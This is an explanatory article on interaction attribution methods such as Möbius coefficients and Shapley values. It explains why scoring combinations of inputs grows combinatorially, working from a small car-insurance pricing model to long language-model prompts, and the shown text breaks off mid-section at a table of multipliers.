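# Why explaining combinations of inputs is so much harder than explaining single inputs: from a small insurance model to a large language model

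## What does it mean to explain one input, and what is an interaction?

An attribution method explains a machine learning model's output by scoring the model's inputs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes the basic idea as distributing the model's prediction for one case over the parts of that case. Each part that receives a score is an input. In a car-insurance model, the inputs are rating factors, such as the driver's age or the type of car. In the prompt of a large language model, they may be words, sentences or whole documents. The number of inputs, n, is around ten in a small insurance model and can exceed a thousand in a prompt.

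Most people who ask for an explanation want one score per input, and many methods provide this. But the effect of one input often depends on which others are present. This joint effect belongs to a group of inputs, so a list of single scores has no entry for it.

### Masking and the value function

Many attribution methods use masking, which means they remove an input or replace it with a neutral value and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including several of the most widely used, work this way. Three choices fully specify each method: how it removes inputs, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises those measurements as an explanation.

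The first choice is simple for text but awkward for tables of data. You can replace a word with a placeholder, but an insurance model needs some value for the driver's age. The usual remedy is to run the model with values from other people's records and average the results. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) used both techniques in *Learning to Understand*. They replaced words in film reviews with the token for an unknown word, and filled in a breast-cancer classifier's masked measurements from the rest of the data.

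Masking turns the model into a function of sets. Let S be the set of inputs kept, and let the value function f(S) be the model's output when all other inputs are masked. With every input kept, f equals the ordinary output, and f(∅) is the output with everything masked. (Some papers let S stand for the masked inputs instead.) One run of the model on one masked version is a model call. Calls to a large model take time and cost money, so *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) aims to compute attributions with as few maskings as possible.

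The output must be a single number because every score comes from a subtraction. An insurance price is a number already. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has a numerical score for each class, the logit, which it later converts into a probability. A language model that writes an answer is harder, since nobody can subtract one paragraph from another. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call the functions that bridge this gap scalarizers. Their main one holds the original answer fixed and measures how probable the model makes that same answer once parts of the prompt are masked. If the original answer consists of the tokens (words or word pieces) y₁ to y_ℓ, then

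f(S) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, prompt with only S kept).

Some commercial models return text but no probabilities. One can then have the model answer the masked prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these text-only measures led to explanations close to those from the probabilities. Still, an attribution always explains the chosen number. A similarity score can fall because the wording of an answer changed while its content stayed the same, and the attribution will then credit inputs that affected only the wording.

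### The interaction of two inputs

The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has become a standard example. Kang and colleagues ran it through a version of BERT, an early language model, that others had adapted to judge sentiment. The full sentence scored +0.98, but masking "never" dropped the score to −0.96. The table below uses invented round numbers to show the arithmetic. It treats only "never" and "fails" as inputs and leaves the other four words in place.

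| Kept | Sentence | f (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | Her acting … … to impress | +1 |
| "never" only | Her acting never … to impress | −1 |
| "fails" only | Her acting … fails to impress | −2 |
| both words | Her acting never fails to impress | +2 |

Adding "never" by itself moves the output from +1 to −1, an effect of −2. Adding "fails" by itself has an effect of −3. If the two effects simply accumulated, the pair would have an effect of −5 and the full sentence would score −4. In fact it scores +2, so the joint effect is +1. The difference between +1 and −5 is +6, and this difference is the interaction:

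interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)
= 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = +6.

The last term, f(neither), has a plus sign because all three effects are measured from it. Computing the joint effect subtracts f(neither) once, and subtracting the two separate effects adds it back twice.

The +6 can also be read as the change in one word's effect when the other word is present. Adding "never" lowers the score by 2 when "fails" is masked but raises it by 4, from −2 to +2, when "fails" is kept, a difference of 6. The effect of "fails" also changes by 6, from −3 when "never" is masked to +3 when it is kept. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines interactions this way, as contextual dependence between inputs that jointly affect a prediction. A model that only adds up separate contributions has no such dependence, so its interaction is zero.

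The definition extends to larger groups. The order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it: a pair has order 2, a triple order 3. For a triple one has to subtract the three single effects and also the three pair interactions, since whatever a pair already accounts for is not the work of all three. Written out for inputs a, b and c, this comes to

f(abc) − f(ab) − f(ac) − f(bc) + f(a) + f(b) + f(c) − f(∅).

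The signs alternate with the size of the set. For a group T of any size, the pure joint effect is

F(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · f(S), summed over all subsets S of T,

where |T| is the number of inputs in T. This quantity is the Möbius coefficient of T. A pair requires four values of f and a triple requires eight. (Other decompositions of f exist, including one into Fourier coefficients, which has advantages in the search for large interactions.)

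Adding up the Möbius coefficients F(T) over all groups T inside S also gives back the original function value f(S). In the example, the coefficients are +1 for the empty set, −2 for "never", −3 for "fails" and +6 for the pair, and they add up to +2. Masking a word removes from the sum every coefficient whose group contains that word. Without "never", the −2 and the +6 disappear, which leaves 1 − 3 = −2, as in the table.

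The size of the interaction between two words depends on what surrounds them during the measurement. A Möbius coefficient starts from the fully masked input. If all six words of the sentence counted as inputs, the coefficient of "never" and "fails" would describe those two words among four placeholders, where there may be little sentiment to reverse. The +6 was measured with the other words in place, so it would be the sum of the coefficients of all groups that contain both words, including triples such as "never", "fails" and "impress".

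### The Shapley value

A single-input attribution assigns one score to each input and none to groups of inputs. The word "never" has an effect of −2 in one context and +4 in the other, and neither is obviously the right score. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time from the full sentence, gives +4 for "never" and +3 for "fails". These scores add up to +7, but the two words together moved the output by only +1.

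The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and it became, as Hart noted in *Shapley Value* (2008), a central concept of cooperative game theory. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In attribution the players are inputs. One lists all orders in which the inputs could be added, notes how much the output changes when a given input arrives, and takes the mean. For two words there are two orders:

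- "never" first: "never" contributes −2, then "fails" contributes +3.
- "fails" first: "fails" contributes −3, then "never" contributes +4.

The Shapley value of "never" is (−2 + 4)/2 = +1, and that of "fails" is (3 − 3)/2 = 0.

For n inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ],

with the sum running over all sets S that do not contain input i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) applies this formula to adjectives in prompts, with the accuracy of a language model's output as f, and it turns to a separate, focused study for the interactions between words.

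The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The first is that the scores add up to the total. The second is that two inputs that contribute equally in every context receive equal scores, and the third is that an input that never changes the output receives zero. The fourth is more technical and requires that an input's score for the sum of two value functions equal the sum of its scores for each.

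*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that an empty prompt to a language model is still a valid prompt with its own output. The first condition therefore requires the scores to add up to f(all) − f(∅), not f(all). In the example this is 2 − 1 = +1, which matches the sum of the scores, 1 + 0. The paper also shows that the condition can fail when the model picks its words partly at random, because two runs on the same masked prompt may differ, so terms that should cancel do not. Storing and reusing the first result for each masked prompt makes the scores add up again, but that first result may not be typical.

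The scores +1 and 0 are correct by the standard that defines them, but they would mislead a reader into concluding that "never" is mildly positive and "fails" is irrelevant. Suppose instead that the values were +1 with neither word, +2 with "never" only, +1 with "fails" only and +2 with both. Here "never" always adds 1 and "fails" never adds anything, so the interaction is zero. The Shapley values are again +1 and 0, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell the two cases apart.

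If each input gets one number and the numbers must add up to the total, any formula has to include the +6 in the scores of the single words. The Shapley value divides it equally, so "never" receives −2 + 3 and "fails" receives −3 + 3, though another rule might divide it differently. Kang and colleagues explain in *Learning to Understand* that, in general, an input's Shapley value is the sum of F(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain it. Only an interaction index, which also assigns scores to groups, can assign the +6 to the pair.

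Measurements on real models show the same thing. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that single-input methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in this sentence, and so miss the double negative. Butler and colleagues also altered the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway tram, so that one answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose that answer only 8% of the time. Shapley-based scores attributed the errors mainly to individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing that word with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the result. A method that looks for interactions found a strong joint effect of order 4, involving two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the errors almost disappeared. These results don't establish whether changing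 "pulling" and "lever" alone would have been enough, but they do show that the highest single-input scores were misleading about which words to change.

### Interaction in the model, correlation in the data

Two inputs interact in a model when the effect of one on the output depends on the other. Interaction is easy to confuse with correlation, which is a property of the data rather than the model. Correlated inputs tend to take related values whatever the model does with them, and either property can occur without the other.

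König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use house prices to show how an interaction differs from a correlation. Longitude and latitude interact because each is of limited use alone, but together they fix the location and become highly predictive once combined with the other inputs. Distance from the ocean is useful by itself, but it is correlated with location, so it is redundant in a model that already has the exact location.

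König and colleagues use a value function that measures how well inputs predict prices across a whole dataset, rather than the output for one case. They prove that this kind of value function can fail to separate interaction from redundancy. In their example the target is X₁ + X₂ + c·X₁X₂. With c = 0 and uncorrelated inputs, each input explains half of the variation in the target and both together explain all of it. With c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, the shares are the same, because the gain from the interaction and the loss from the redundancy cancel exactly.

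When f describes a single output, the masking method determines whether correlations between inputs affect the explanation. Take an insurance model, again with invented numbers, that uses only the driver's age and ignores years of experience. The average price is 500, and an 18-year-old pays 700. Suppose that all drivers in the data with less than a year's experience are 18, and that we are explaining the price for one of them. If masking replaces age with values from drivers with the same experience, keeping only experience gives 700, because those drivers are all 18 too. The interaction is then 700 − 700 − 700 + 500 = −200, and the Shapley value for experience is 100, even though the model ignores experience. If masking instead draws ages from all drivers, keeping only experience gives 500, and both the interaction and the Shapley value for experience are zero, as they should be for a description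 of this model.

Covert and colleagues nevertheless favour the first kind of filling-in, arguing that only it is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and König and colleagues need it because they study the data. The second kind is better for someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it requires the model to set prices for drivers who do not exist, such as a 60-year-old in their first year of driving or an 18-year-old with thirty years of driving experience.

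## How fast does the number of combinations grow?

The film-review example treated two words as inputs, so there was only one interaction to compute. A third input would add two pairs and a triple, and a fourth would add three pairs, three triples and a group of four. Each new input can combine with every existing input and group, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of inputs.

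### Counting the groups

With n inputs, a single-input attribution produces n scores. There are n ways to choose the first input of a pair and n − 1 ways to choose the second. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, once in each order, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten inputs have 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs.

Real pricing models stay in this range. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) starts from seven significant factors, which form 21 possible pairs, and keeps five of those pairs. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, search for interactions in French motor insurance data with nine rating factors and therefore 36 pairs. Their two credit datasets have 23 inputs each, which form 253 pairs.

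The same reasoning works for larger groups. Three inputs can appear in six different orders, so the number of triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. For groups of order k the count is "n choose k":

C(n, k) = n(n − 1) … (n − k + 1) / k!

Ten inputs have 120 triples, 210 groups of four and 252 groups of five. The counts fall for larger groups, because choosing six inputs to include is the same as choosing four to leave out.

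The total over all sizes is simpler to derive. Each input is either in a group or outside it, so n inputs allow 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^n different groups. One is empty and n contain a single input, which leaves 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more. For ten inputs, this is 1,024 − 10 − 1 = 1,013.

With n inputs, there are also 2^n masked versions, one for each choice of which inputs to keep. Computing every Möbius coefficient exactly requires the model's output on every masked version, so ten inputs require 1,024 model calls.

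| Inputs (n) | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75,287,520 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 1.66 × 10^8 | about 8.3 × 10^12 | about 10^301 |
| 256,000 | about 3.3 × 10^10 | about 2.8 × 10^15 | about 9.2 × 10^24 | about 10^77,064 |

### Capped and uncapped order

For any fixed group size, the number of groups grows roughly as a power of n, the number of inputs. Doubling n doubles the number of single scores, multiplies the number of pairs by about four and multiplies the number of triples by about eight. Going from 10 inputs to 1,000 multiplies the number of single scores by 100, pairs by 11,100 and triples by about 1.4 million.

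Computer scientists write this as O(n^d), which means the number of groups up to order d grows no faster than a constant times n^d. The notation describes the rate of growth, so n^d can be far from the actual count. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives 100^5, or ten billion, as the number of possible order-5 interactions among 100 inputs. The actual number is about 75 million. The larger figure counts each group 120 times, once for each ordering of its five members, and also includes selections that repeat an input.

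If groups can be any size, their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Each new input doubles the number of groups, because every existing group now comes in two versions, with and without the new input. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, and thirty form more than a billion. A computer checking a billion groups per second would need about 40 trillion years for 100 inputs. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at around 20 inputs.

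Capping groups at five inputs makes little difference in a small model. With ten inputs, groups of two to five make up 627 of the 1,013 possible groups, so an analyst who can compute those can probably compute the rest. With 1,000 inputs, the same cap reduces the number of groups from about 10^301 to about 8 × 10^12, which is still far too many to examine one at a time.

The cap also has to stay small compared with n. With 1,000 inputs, a cap of 500 would still leave more than half of all possible groups. Any cap relies on the assumption that interactions among larger groups are unimportant. If an important interaction involves six inputs, an explanation that stops at groups of five has no entry for it.

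The number n depends on what counts as an input. *ProxySPEX*, by Butler and colleagues, uses sentences as inputs for questions about Wikipedia articles, with 64 to 128 inputs per case. For film reviews it uses words, with 256 to 512 inputs. The largest cases have 8,128 pairs of sentences and 130,816 pairs of words. Larger units leave fewer combinations to consider, but they hide interactions within a unit. If the whole sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" were one input, it would get a single score, which would not show the interaction between "never" and "fails".

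### Inputs and the values they take

The count so far includes each group of inputs once, which is enough to explain one output. But a pricing model has to work for every customer, and a customer's age or car can take many values, so the number of combinations also grows with the number of values per input.

Parameters are easy to count in a generalised linear model, long the standard pricing model in insurance, because it has a separate coefficient for each level of a categorical factor except the reference level. A factor with eight levels, such as eight regions, needs seven coefficients for the differences from the reference level. Ten such factors need 10 × 7 = 70 coefficients, plus a constant.

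Two of these factors form a table with 8 × 8 = 64 cells. The constant accounts for one degree of freedom, and the two factors' separate effects account for seven each. This leaves 64 − 1 − 7 − 7 = 49, or 7 × 7, for the interaction. *Synthetic data for ratemaking* (2025) describes the underlying rule that an interaction with a categorical factor adds one term for each category except the reference.

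With L levels per factor, the interactions of order k therefore need C(n, k) · (L − 1)^k parameters:

- single factors: 10 × 7 = 70
- pairs: 45 × 49 = 2,205
- triples: 120 × 343 = 41,160

From single factors to triples, the number of groups rises by a factor of 12 and the number of parameters by a factor of 588. Counting the constant and the terms of every order up to ten gives a total of (1 + 7)^10 = 8^10, or about 1.07 billion parameters. This is also the number of possible customer profiles, so a model with every interaction would have one free parameter per profile.

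Real factors often have more levels than this. *Machine Learning with High-Cardinality Categorical Features in Actuarial Applications* (2023) deals with factors that have a great many levels and therefore need many parameters. If one factor had 500 levels, its interaction with a single eight-level factor would need 499 × 7 = 3,493 parameters, more than all the pairs in the example combined. Many combinations of levels would have few or no customers, which would make their effects hard to estimate.

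Numerical factors have no natural levels, so many methods divide them into intervals, or bins. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) studies a model that learns one effect for each bin of a factor and, for a pair of factors, one effect for each combination of their bins. Gao and Sun instead evaluate a fitted model at chosen values. With 12 values per input, each pair has 144 combinations, and 50 inputs have 1,225 pairs.

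In a test of that size, Gao and Sun needed about 1.7 billion predictions because they averaged each cell over thousands of records. Their model was small, so this took only about four minutes on one graphics processor. The same procedure for triples would involve 19,600 groups of 1,728 cells each. With 192 times as many cells, it would take about 13 hours at the same speed.

The individual cells matter because an interaction can be uneven across its table. In one split of the French data, a single cell (new cars of one brand) accounts for 64% of the strength of the strongest interaction. One number for the pair would show that vehicle age and brand interact, but an actuary also needs to know which cars to charge more.

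Nobody could write such a table for a language model. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, any of which can appear at any position in the text. A table for just two positions would need about 10^10 interaction parameters, and all pairs of positions in a 1,000-token prompt would need about 5 × 10^15. There are 10^5,000 possible prompts of that length, so the model will never process most of them.

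Masking avoids this second source of growth because each input of a fixed prompt then has only two states. With L = 2, the factor (L − 1)^k equals one, so each group needs one coefficient regardless of vocabulary size, and the total is again 2^n. But the explanation covers only that prompt, so explaining the next one means starting again, whereas an insurer can reuse its table of age and region effects for the next customer.

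### The role of model size

The number of possible combinations depends on the number of inputs, although people often attribute the difficulty to the number of parameters in a large language model. A neural network with ten inputs has 1,013 possible groups of two or more inputs, whether it has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Counting parameters is nearly the same as counting effects in a generalised linear model, because each coefficient belongs to a particular factor or combination, but a neural network's parameters don't correspond to effects in this way.

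A model with more parameters doesn't necessarily take more inputs. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists the context windows of several models, meaning the maximum amount of text each can process at once. Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters and a window of 256,000 tokens, while MiniMax M2.7 has 230 billion parameters and a window of 200,000 tokens. If every token is an input, the smaller model allows about 33 billion pairs and the larger one about 20 billion.

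The one exception to this rule is research that explains a model through its internal components instead of its prompt. Butler and colleagues, for example, use attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate tokens to one another. In such work, n is the number of components studied, which usually rises with model size.

For prompts, model size matters indirectly, because developers have built models that read ever longer inputs. A window of 256,000 tokens, the last row of the table, is no longer unusual. At the rate of 1.33 tokens per English word that Belcak and colleagues use, it holds about 192,000 words, slightly more than *Great Expectations*. They list a window of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, while Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* lists one million for Opus 4.6. This fivefold increase multiplies the number of possible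 pairs by 25. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum of 922,000 input tokens, which form about 425 billion pairs.

These are maximum lengths, and most prompts are shorter. Belcak and colleagues argue that long contexts are often unnecessary, because in their tests, models lost little or no accuracy when software regularly condensed the accumulated text. They describe short contexts as roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, but even 16,000 tokens form about 128 million pairs.

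A model's design also affects which orders it can represent. The car-insurance model that Krúpová and colleagues study adds up effects of single factors and selected pairs, so it cannot contain an interaction of order three. For one randomly chosen policyholder, they compared it with two other models, one built from decision trees and the other a neural network. In both, interactions of up to order eight contributed to some factors' scores, and the researchers note that computing such high orders quickly becomes prohibitive. They compared different types of model but did not vary their size, so the result does not show whether larger language models rely on higher orders than smaller ones.

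The counts cover possible interactions, and two models with the same count can behave very differently. A purely additive model with 1,000 inputs has about 10^301 possible interactions, but all of them are zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both have windows of 1.05 million tokens, but OpenAI reports scores of 73.8% and 96.3%, respectively, on a test of retrieving information from texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. The test does not measure interactions, but it suggests that the newer model makes better use of distant parts of its input, where an interaction could involve passages hundreds of pages apart.

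## How are combinations explained in a small insurance model?

When a model has around ten inputs, a computer can work through every combination of them. A small insurance model is therefore useful for showing what a complete explanation looks like and which difficulties remain even then.

### What the model predicts

A claim-frequency model predicts the number of claims on a policy per year of cover. The insurer multiplies this by the expected cost of a claim (the severity), which usually comes from a second model, to get the expected cost of the policy. The insurer bases the premium on that cost. Most drivers make no claim in a given year, so frequencies are small. A frequency of 0.05 means one claim every twenty years on average.

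Krúpová and colleagues predict frequency from eight rating factors. Four describe the policyholder: the driver's age, the years since they got their licence, whether a novice is the second driver, and the French bonus-malus coefficient. This coefficient starts at 1, falls by 5% for each year without an accident until it reaches 0.5, and rises after an accident. The other four are the car's price class, its use, the geographical zone and the calendar year.

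Insurers must be able to justify why one customer pays more than another, and to check that a pricing model does not discriminate unintentionally. Krúpová and colleagues note that this keeps simple models in wide use, although more flexible ones often predict better. *Bridging transparency and predictive power* (Luteijn, Tam and Fan, 2026) describes the same situation in life insurance and cites a British professional standard that requires actuaries to understand their models' limitations and identify material biases. An insurer that charges young drivers of powerful cars more should be able to say how much of the price comes from the driver's age, how much from the car, and how much from the combination.

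### Multipliers, curves and surfaces

The generalised linear model adds up one coefficient for each factor and relates the sum to the prediction through a link function, which for claim frequency is normally the logarithm:

log(frequency) = β₀ + β(age) + β(car) + …

Here β₀ belongs to a reference customer, who has the reference level of every factor. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

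frequency = base frequency × age multiplier × car multiplier × …

An actuary can print the multipliers in a table, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. But the model contains an interaction only if someone adds a term for it, and Luteijn and colleagues point out that finding curved effects and interactions this way takes a lot of manual work.

The explainable boosting machine automates much of this work while keeping the sum. It replaces each coefficient with a curve and adds surfaces for a few selected pairs:

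log(frequency) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Training starts from a constant. The algorithm then takes one factor, say age, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of that tree to the age curve. It does the same for each of the other factors, then starts again with the first, often for thousands of rounds. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation for InterpretML's open-source implementation, the steps are so small that the order of the factors does not matter. Cycling through the factors also limits the problems caused by factors that carry similar information. Each finished curve works as a lookup table, so a prediction requires only a few lookups and additions.

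In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) first fit the curves, then hold them fixed and fit surfaces for pairs of factors to the remaining errors. To choose the pairs, they rank all of them with a procedure called FAST. For each pair, FAST makes one cut in each factor, for example at age 25 and at 150 horsepower, which divides the customers into four groups. It predicts the average remaining error in each group and measures the squared error that is left. It tries every position of the two cuts and uses the lowest squared error as the pair's score.

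This is a crude model of an interaction, but it is quick to compute because running totals let the computer evaluate a new cut without rereading the records. Lou and colleagues tested FAST on artificial data with ten inputs, 10,000 records and eleven true interacting pairs. It ranked ten of the eleven above every false pair in less than a second. A more accurate method, which retrains the model with and without each interaction, ranked all eleven correctly but took almost a week.

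The amount of data matters more as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and a million records, FAST ranked all true interactions above the false ones in most trials. With 100 inputs, it needed a million records or more to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

### How much the pairs improve predictions

Lou and colleagues found that adding pairs closed most of the gap in error between curves alone and a flexible model built from many decision trees. They used ten datasets, none from insurance. On the five with a numerical target, error was on average 16% lower with pairs than with curves alone, and 17% lower with the flexible model. On the five classification datasets, the reductions were 19% and 21%.

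Krúpová and colleagues compared ten models on car insurance data covering accidental damage from 2012 to 2021. For claim frequency, they used a 10% random sample of the full database. They trained the models on 80% of the records and tested them on the remaining 20%. They set the number of pairs as a fraction of the number of factors, and for frequency the smallest of the three values they tried, 0.5, worked best. Under InterpretML's rule for this setting, eight factors then receive four pair surfaces, out of 28 possible pairs. One surface combines the bonus-malus coefficient with the car's price class, and another combines the presence of a novice second driver with the number of years the main driver has held a licence.

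The table shows the deviance on the test records. Deviance measures error, so lower is better. Its formula differs between frequency and severity, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.3339 | 0.7364 |
| Explainable boosting machine, curves only | 0.3337 | 0.7356 |
| Explainable boosting machine, curves and pairs | 0.3336 | 0.7318 |
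| Neural network (LocalGLMnet) | 0.3345 | 0.7340 |
| GAMboost | 0.3303 | 0.7353 |

For frequency, adding the four pairs improved the model almost not at all, and the improvement was not significant at the 5% level in either of two tests. The neural network can combine all eight factors freely, but it did slightly worse than the curves alone. The best frequency model was GAMboost, a related boosting method whose results are harder to interpret, and the study does not identify the source of its advantage. For severity, the gain from adding pairs was larger, about 0.5%, and was significant in one of the two tests. One of the severity surfaces raises the predicted cost for very young drivers with very old cars.

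Interactions can be large for some customers even though the gain for frequency is small. Accidents are mostly chance, which limits how much any improvement can reduce the average error. A surcharge that affects 1% of policies may matter a great deal to those customers but barely change the total.

In life insurance, Luteijn and colleagues found a clearer benefit from adding pairs. Using 273,402 claims and six factors, they measured how much each model improved on a standard mortality table. A model with only curves improved the deviance by 0.0469, the same type of model with pairs added by 0.0545, and a flexible tree model by 0.0563. Adding pairs therefore closed about 80% of the gap between the curves-only model and the tree model, or about 60% when they tested on the two latest years instead of a random selection. But they had limited each tree in the flexible model to two factors, so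 the comparison doesn't test whether larger groups matter.

The explanation of each prediction is exact, however much the pairs add to accuracy. In the frequency model of Krúpová and colleagues, the log of a customer's predicted frequency equals the constant plus eight curve values and four surface values. If a model has only curves, each curve value is also the factor's Shapley value, provided that masking draws replacement values independently of the factors kept. Krúpová and colleagues confirmed this for their severity model by estimating Shapley values from masked runs, which gave the same contributions apart from minor differences on the test records.

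### The scale of the output

The sum is exact for the logarithm of the frequency, but a customer's premium depends on the frequency itself. In an invented example, the base frequency is 0.05, a young driver multiplies it by 1.5, a powerful car multiplies it by 1.4, and there is no extra term for the combination.

| Customer | Frequency | Log of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.050 | −3.00 |
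| young driver only | 0.075 | −2.59 |
| powerful car only | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| both | 0.105 | −2.25 |

On the log scale, the interaction is −2.25 + 2.59 + 2.66 − 3.00 = 0. On the frequency scale it is

0.105 − 0.075 − 0.070 + 0.050 = 0.010.

The 0.010 arises because the car multiplier applies to a frequency that age has already raised. It equals 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, the base times the two percentage increases. If a claim costs 2,000 euros on average, the expected cost is 100 euros for the reference customer, 50 more for a young driver and 40 more for a powerful car. Adding these gives 190 euros, but the expected cost for a young driver with a powerful car is 210. The extra 20 euros are an interaction in money, even though the actuary put no interaction term in the model.

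In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) discuss the classic puzzle that the product of two variables contains an interaction, but its logarithm is a plain sum. When they blended the two functions in varying proportions, the interaction disappeared only for the pure logarithm.

Now suppose that young drivers have more accidents in powerful cars than the two multipliers imply, so the combination needs an extra factor of 1.2. The frequency for young drivers in powerful cars becomes 0.126. The interaction on the log scale is log 1.2, or about 0.18, and the interaction on the frequency scale rises from 0.010 to 0.031. The extra factor accounts for 0.021 of that 0.031, and multiplying the other two factors accounts for the remaining 0.010.

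The two scales can disagree about the sign of an interaction. If the frequency for both were 0.100, the interaction would be +0.005 in frequency and about −0.05 in logs, because 0.100 is higher than adding the two effects would predict but lower than multiplying them would. An actuary checking whether a table of multipliers is missing a term needs the log scale, while a customer who wants to know where the money goes needs the frequency scale. The scale is part of the value function f(S), so an interaction has a definite size only after someone has chosen the scale.

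### Running every masked version

A neural network can contain interactions of any order, and one can compute them by running the network with different subsets of the inputs masked. A policy with ten factors has only 1,024 masked versions, so one can run them all.

Suppose masking sets a factor to the reference customer's value. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on all 1,024 versions and store the outputs.
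2. Take one factor, such as age. From the stored value of each of the 512 versions that keep it, subtract the value of the version that differs only in masking it.
3. Repeat this for the other nine factors, each time starting from the numbers that the previous pass left behind.

After ten passes and 5,120 subtractions, the number stored for each set is its Möbius coefficient, the pure joint effect of that group.

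The case of the young driver with the powerful car, including the extra factor of 1.2, needs only two passes. The stored outputs are 0.050 for neither, 0.075 for age alone, 0.070 for the car alone and 0.126 for both. The pass for age subtracts 0.050 from 0.075, leaving 0.025, and 0.070 from 0.126, leaving 0.056. The pass for the car subtracts 0.050 from 0.070, leaving 0.020, and 0.025 from 0.056, leaving 0.031. The results are a base of 0.050, single effects of 0.025 for age and 0.020 for the car, and an interaction of 0.031. These four values add up to 0.126, the output for both.

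For ten factors, the same procedure gives the coefficient of every group, up to the single group of ten. Nobody has to guess in advance which groups matter or how large they can be. If masking averages over the values of 1,000 other customers instead of using the reference customer's values, the first step takes about a million predictions. This would take a fraction of a second at the speed reached in Gao and Sun's test on a graphics processor. With the reference customer as the masked state, a million policies would take a few minutes at the same speed.

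A complete list of effects can be long. Consider a customer whose ten factors each have a multiplier of 1.2, in a model with no interaction on the log scale. On that scale, ten equal numbers would explain the prediction completely. On the frequency scale, all 1,013 groups of two or more factors have a nonzero interaction. Each coefficient is the base multiplied by 0.2 once for each factor in the group. With a base of 0.05, this gives 0.002 for a pair and 0.0004 for a triple. The coefficients shrink quickly, but there are many of them: the ten single effects add up to 0.10, the 45 pairs to 0.09 and the 120 triples to 0.048.

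### Thin data in rare cells

These calculations describe the fitted model exactly, but the model may have learned an interaction from very few claims. Suppose an insurer has 200 policy-years of data on young drivers with powerful cars. It should expect 200 × 0.105 = 21 claims if there is no interaction, and about 25 if the extra factor of 1.2 applies. Claim counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number. Here that is between four and five claims, about as large as the difference between the two cases, so the insurer cannot tell them apart.

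The insurer would need about 100 expected claims, or 950 policy-years in this one cell, for the extra claims to amount to two standard deviations, even if it knew all the other multipliers perfectly. If only one in ten of these customers has a third trait, the insurer needs ten times as much data to study all three traits together equally well. Luteijn and colleagues describe the same problem in life insurance, where interactions quickly split the claims into cells with few claims each.

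The frequency models that Krúpová and colleagues compared fit well for predicted frequencies up to about 0.03. Above about 0.06, where there were few observations, predictions differed noticeably from actual claims. Customers with several risky traits tend to fall in this range, so the interactions that raise a price most may also be the least reliable. Retraining the model on random subsets of the data gives an idea of the uncertainty, and Krúpová and colleagues did this to draw bands around their curves.

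Correlated factors can also make two inputs appear to interact when they don't. Lou and colleagues created data in which one input interacted with a second, while a third was strongly correlated with the first. FAST, which examines each pair separately, also selected the false pair of the second and third inputs, but that pair lost most of its weight once the model fitted all selected pairs together. In car insurance, age and years of holding a licence could easily be confused in this way. An actuary should therefore judge a pair by its size in the final model rather than its place in the initial ranking.

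### Moving effects between singles and pairs

Even with unlimited data, the equation of the explainable boosting machine does not determine its own terms. One can move part of a pair surface into the single curves without changing any prediction. In the invented case, these two tables of multipliers give every customer the same frequency:

| Multiplier | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| young driver | 1.5 | 1.8 |
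| powerful car | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| pair | 1.2 if both apply | 0.833 if at least one applies |

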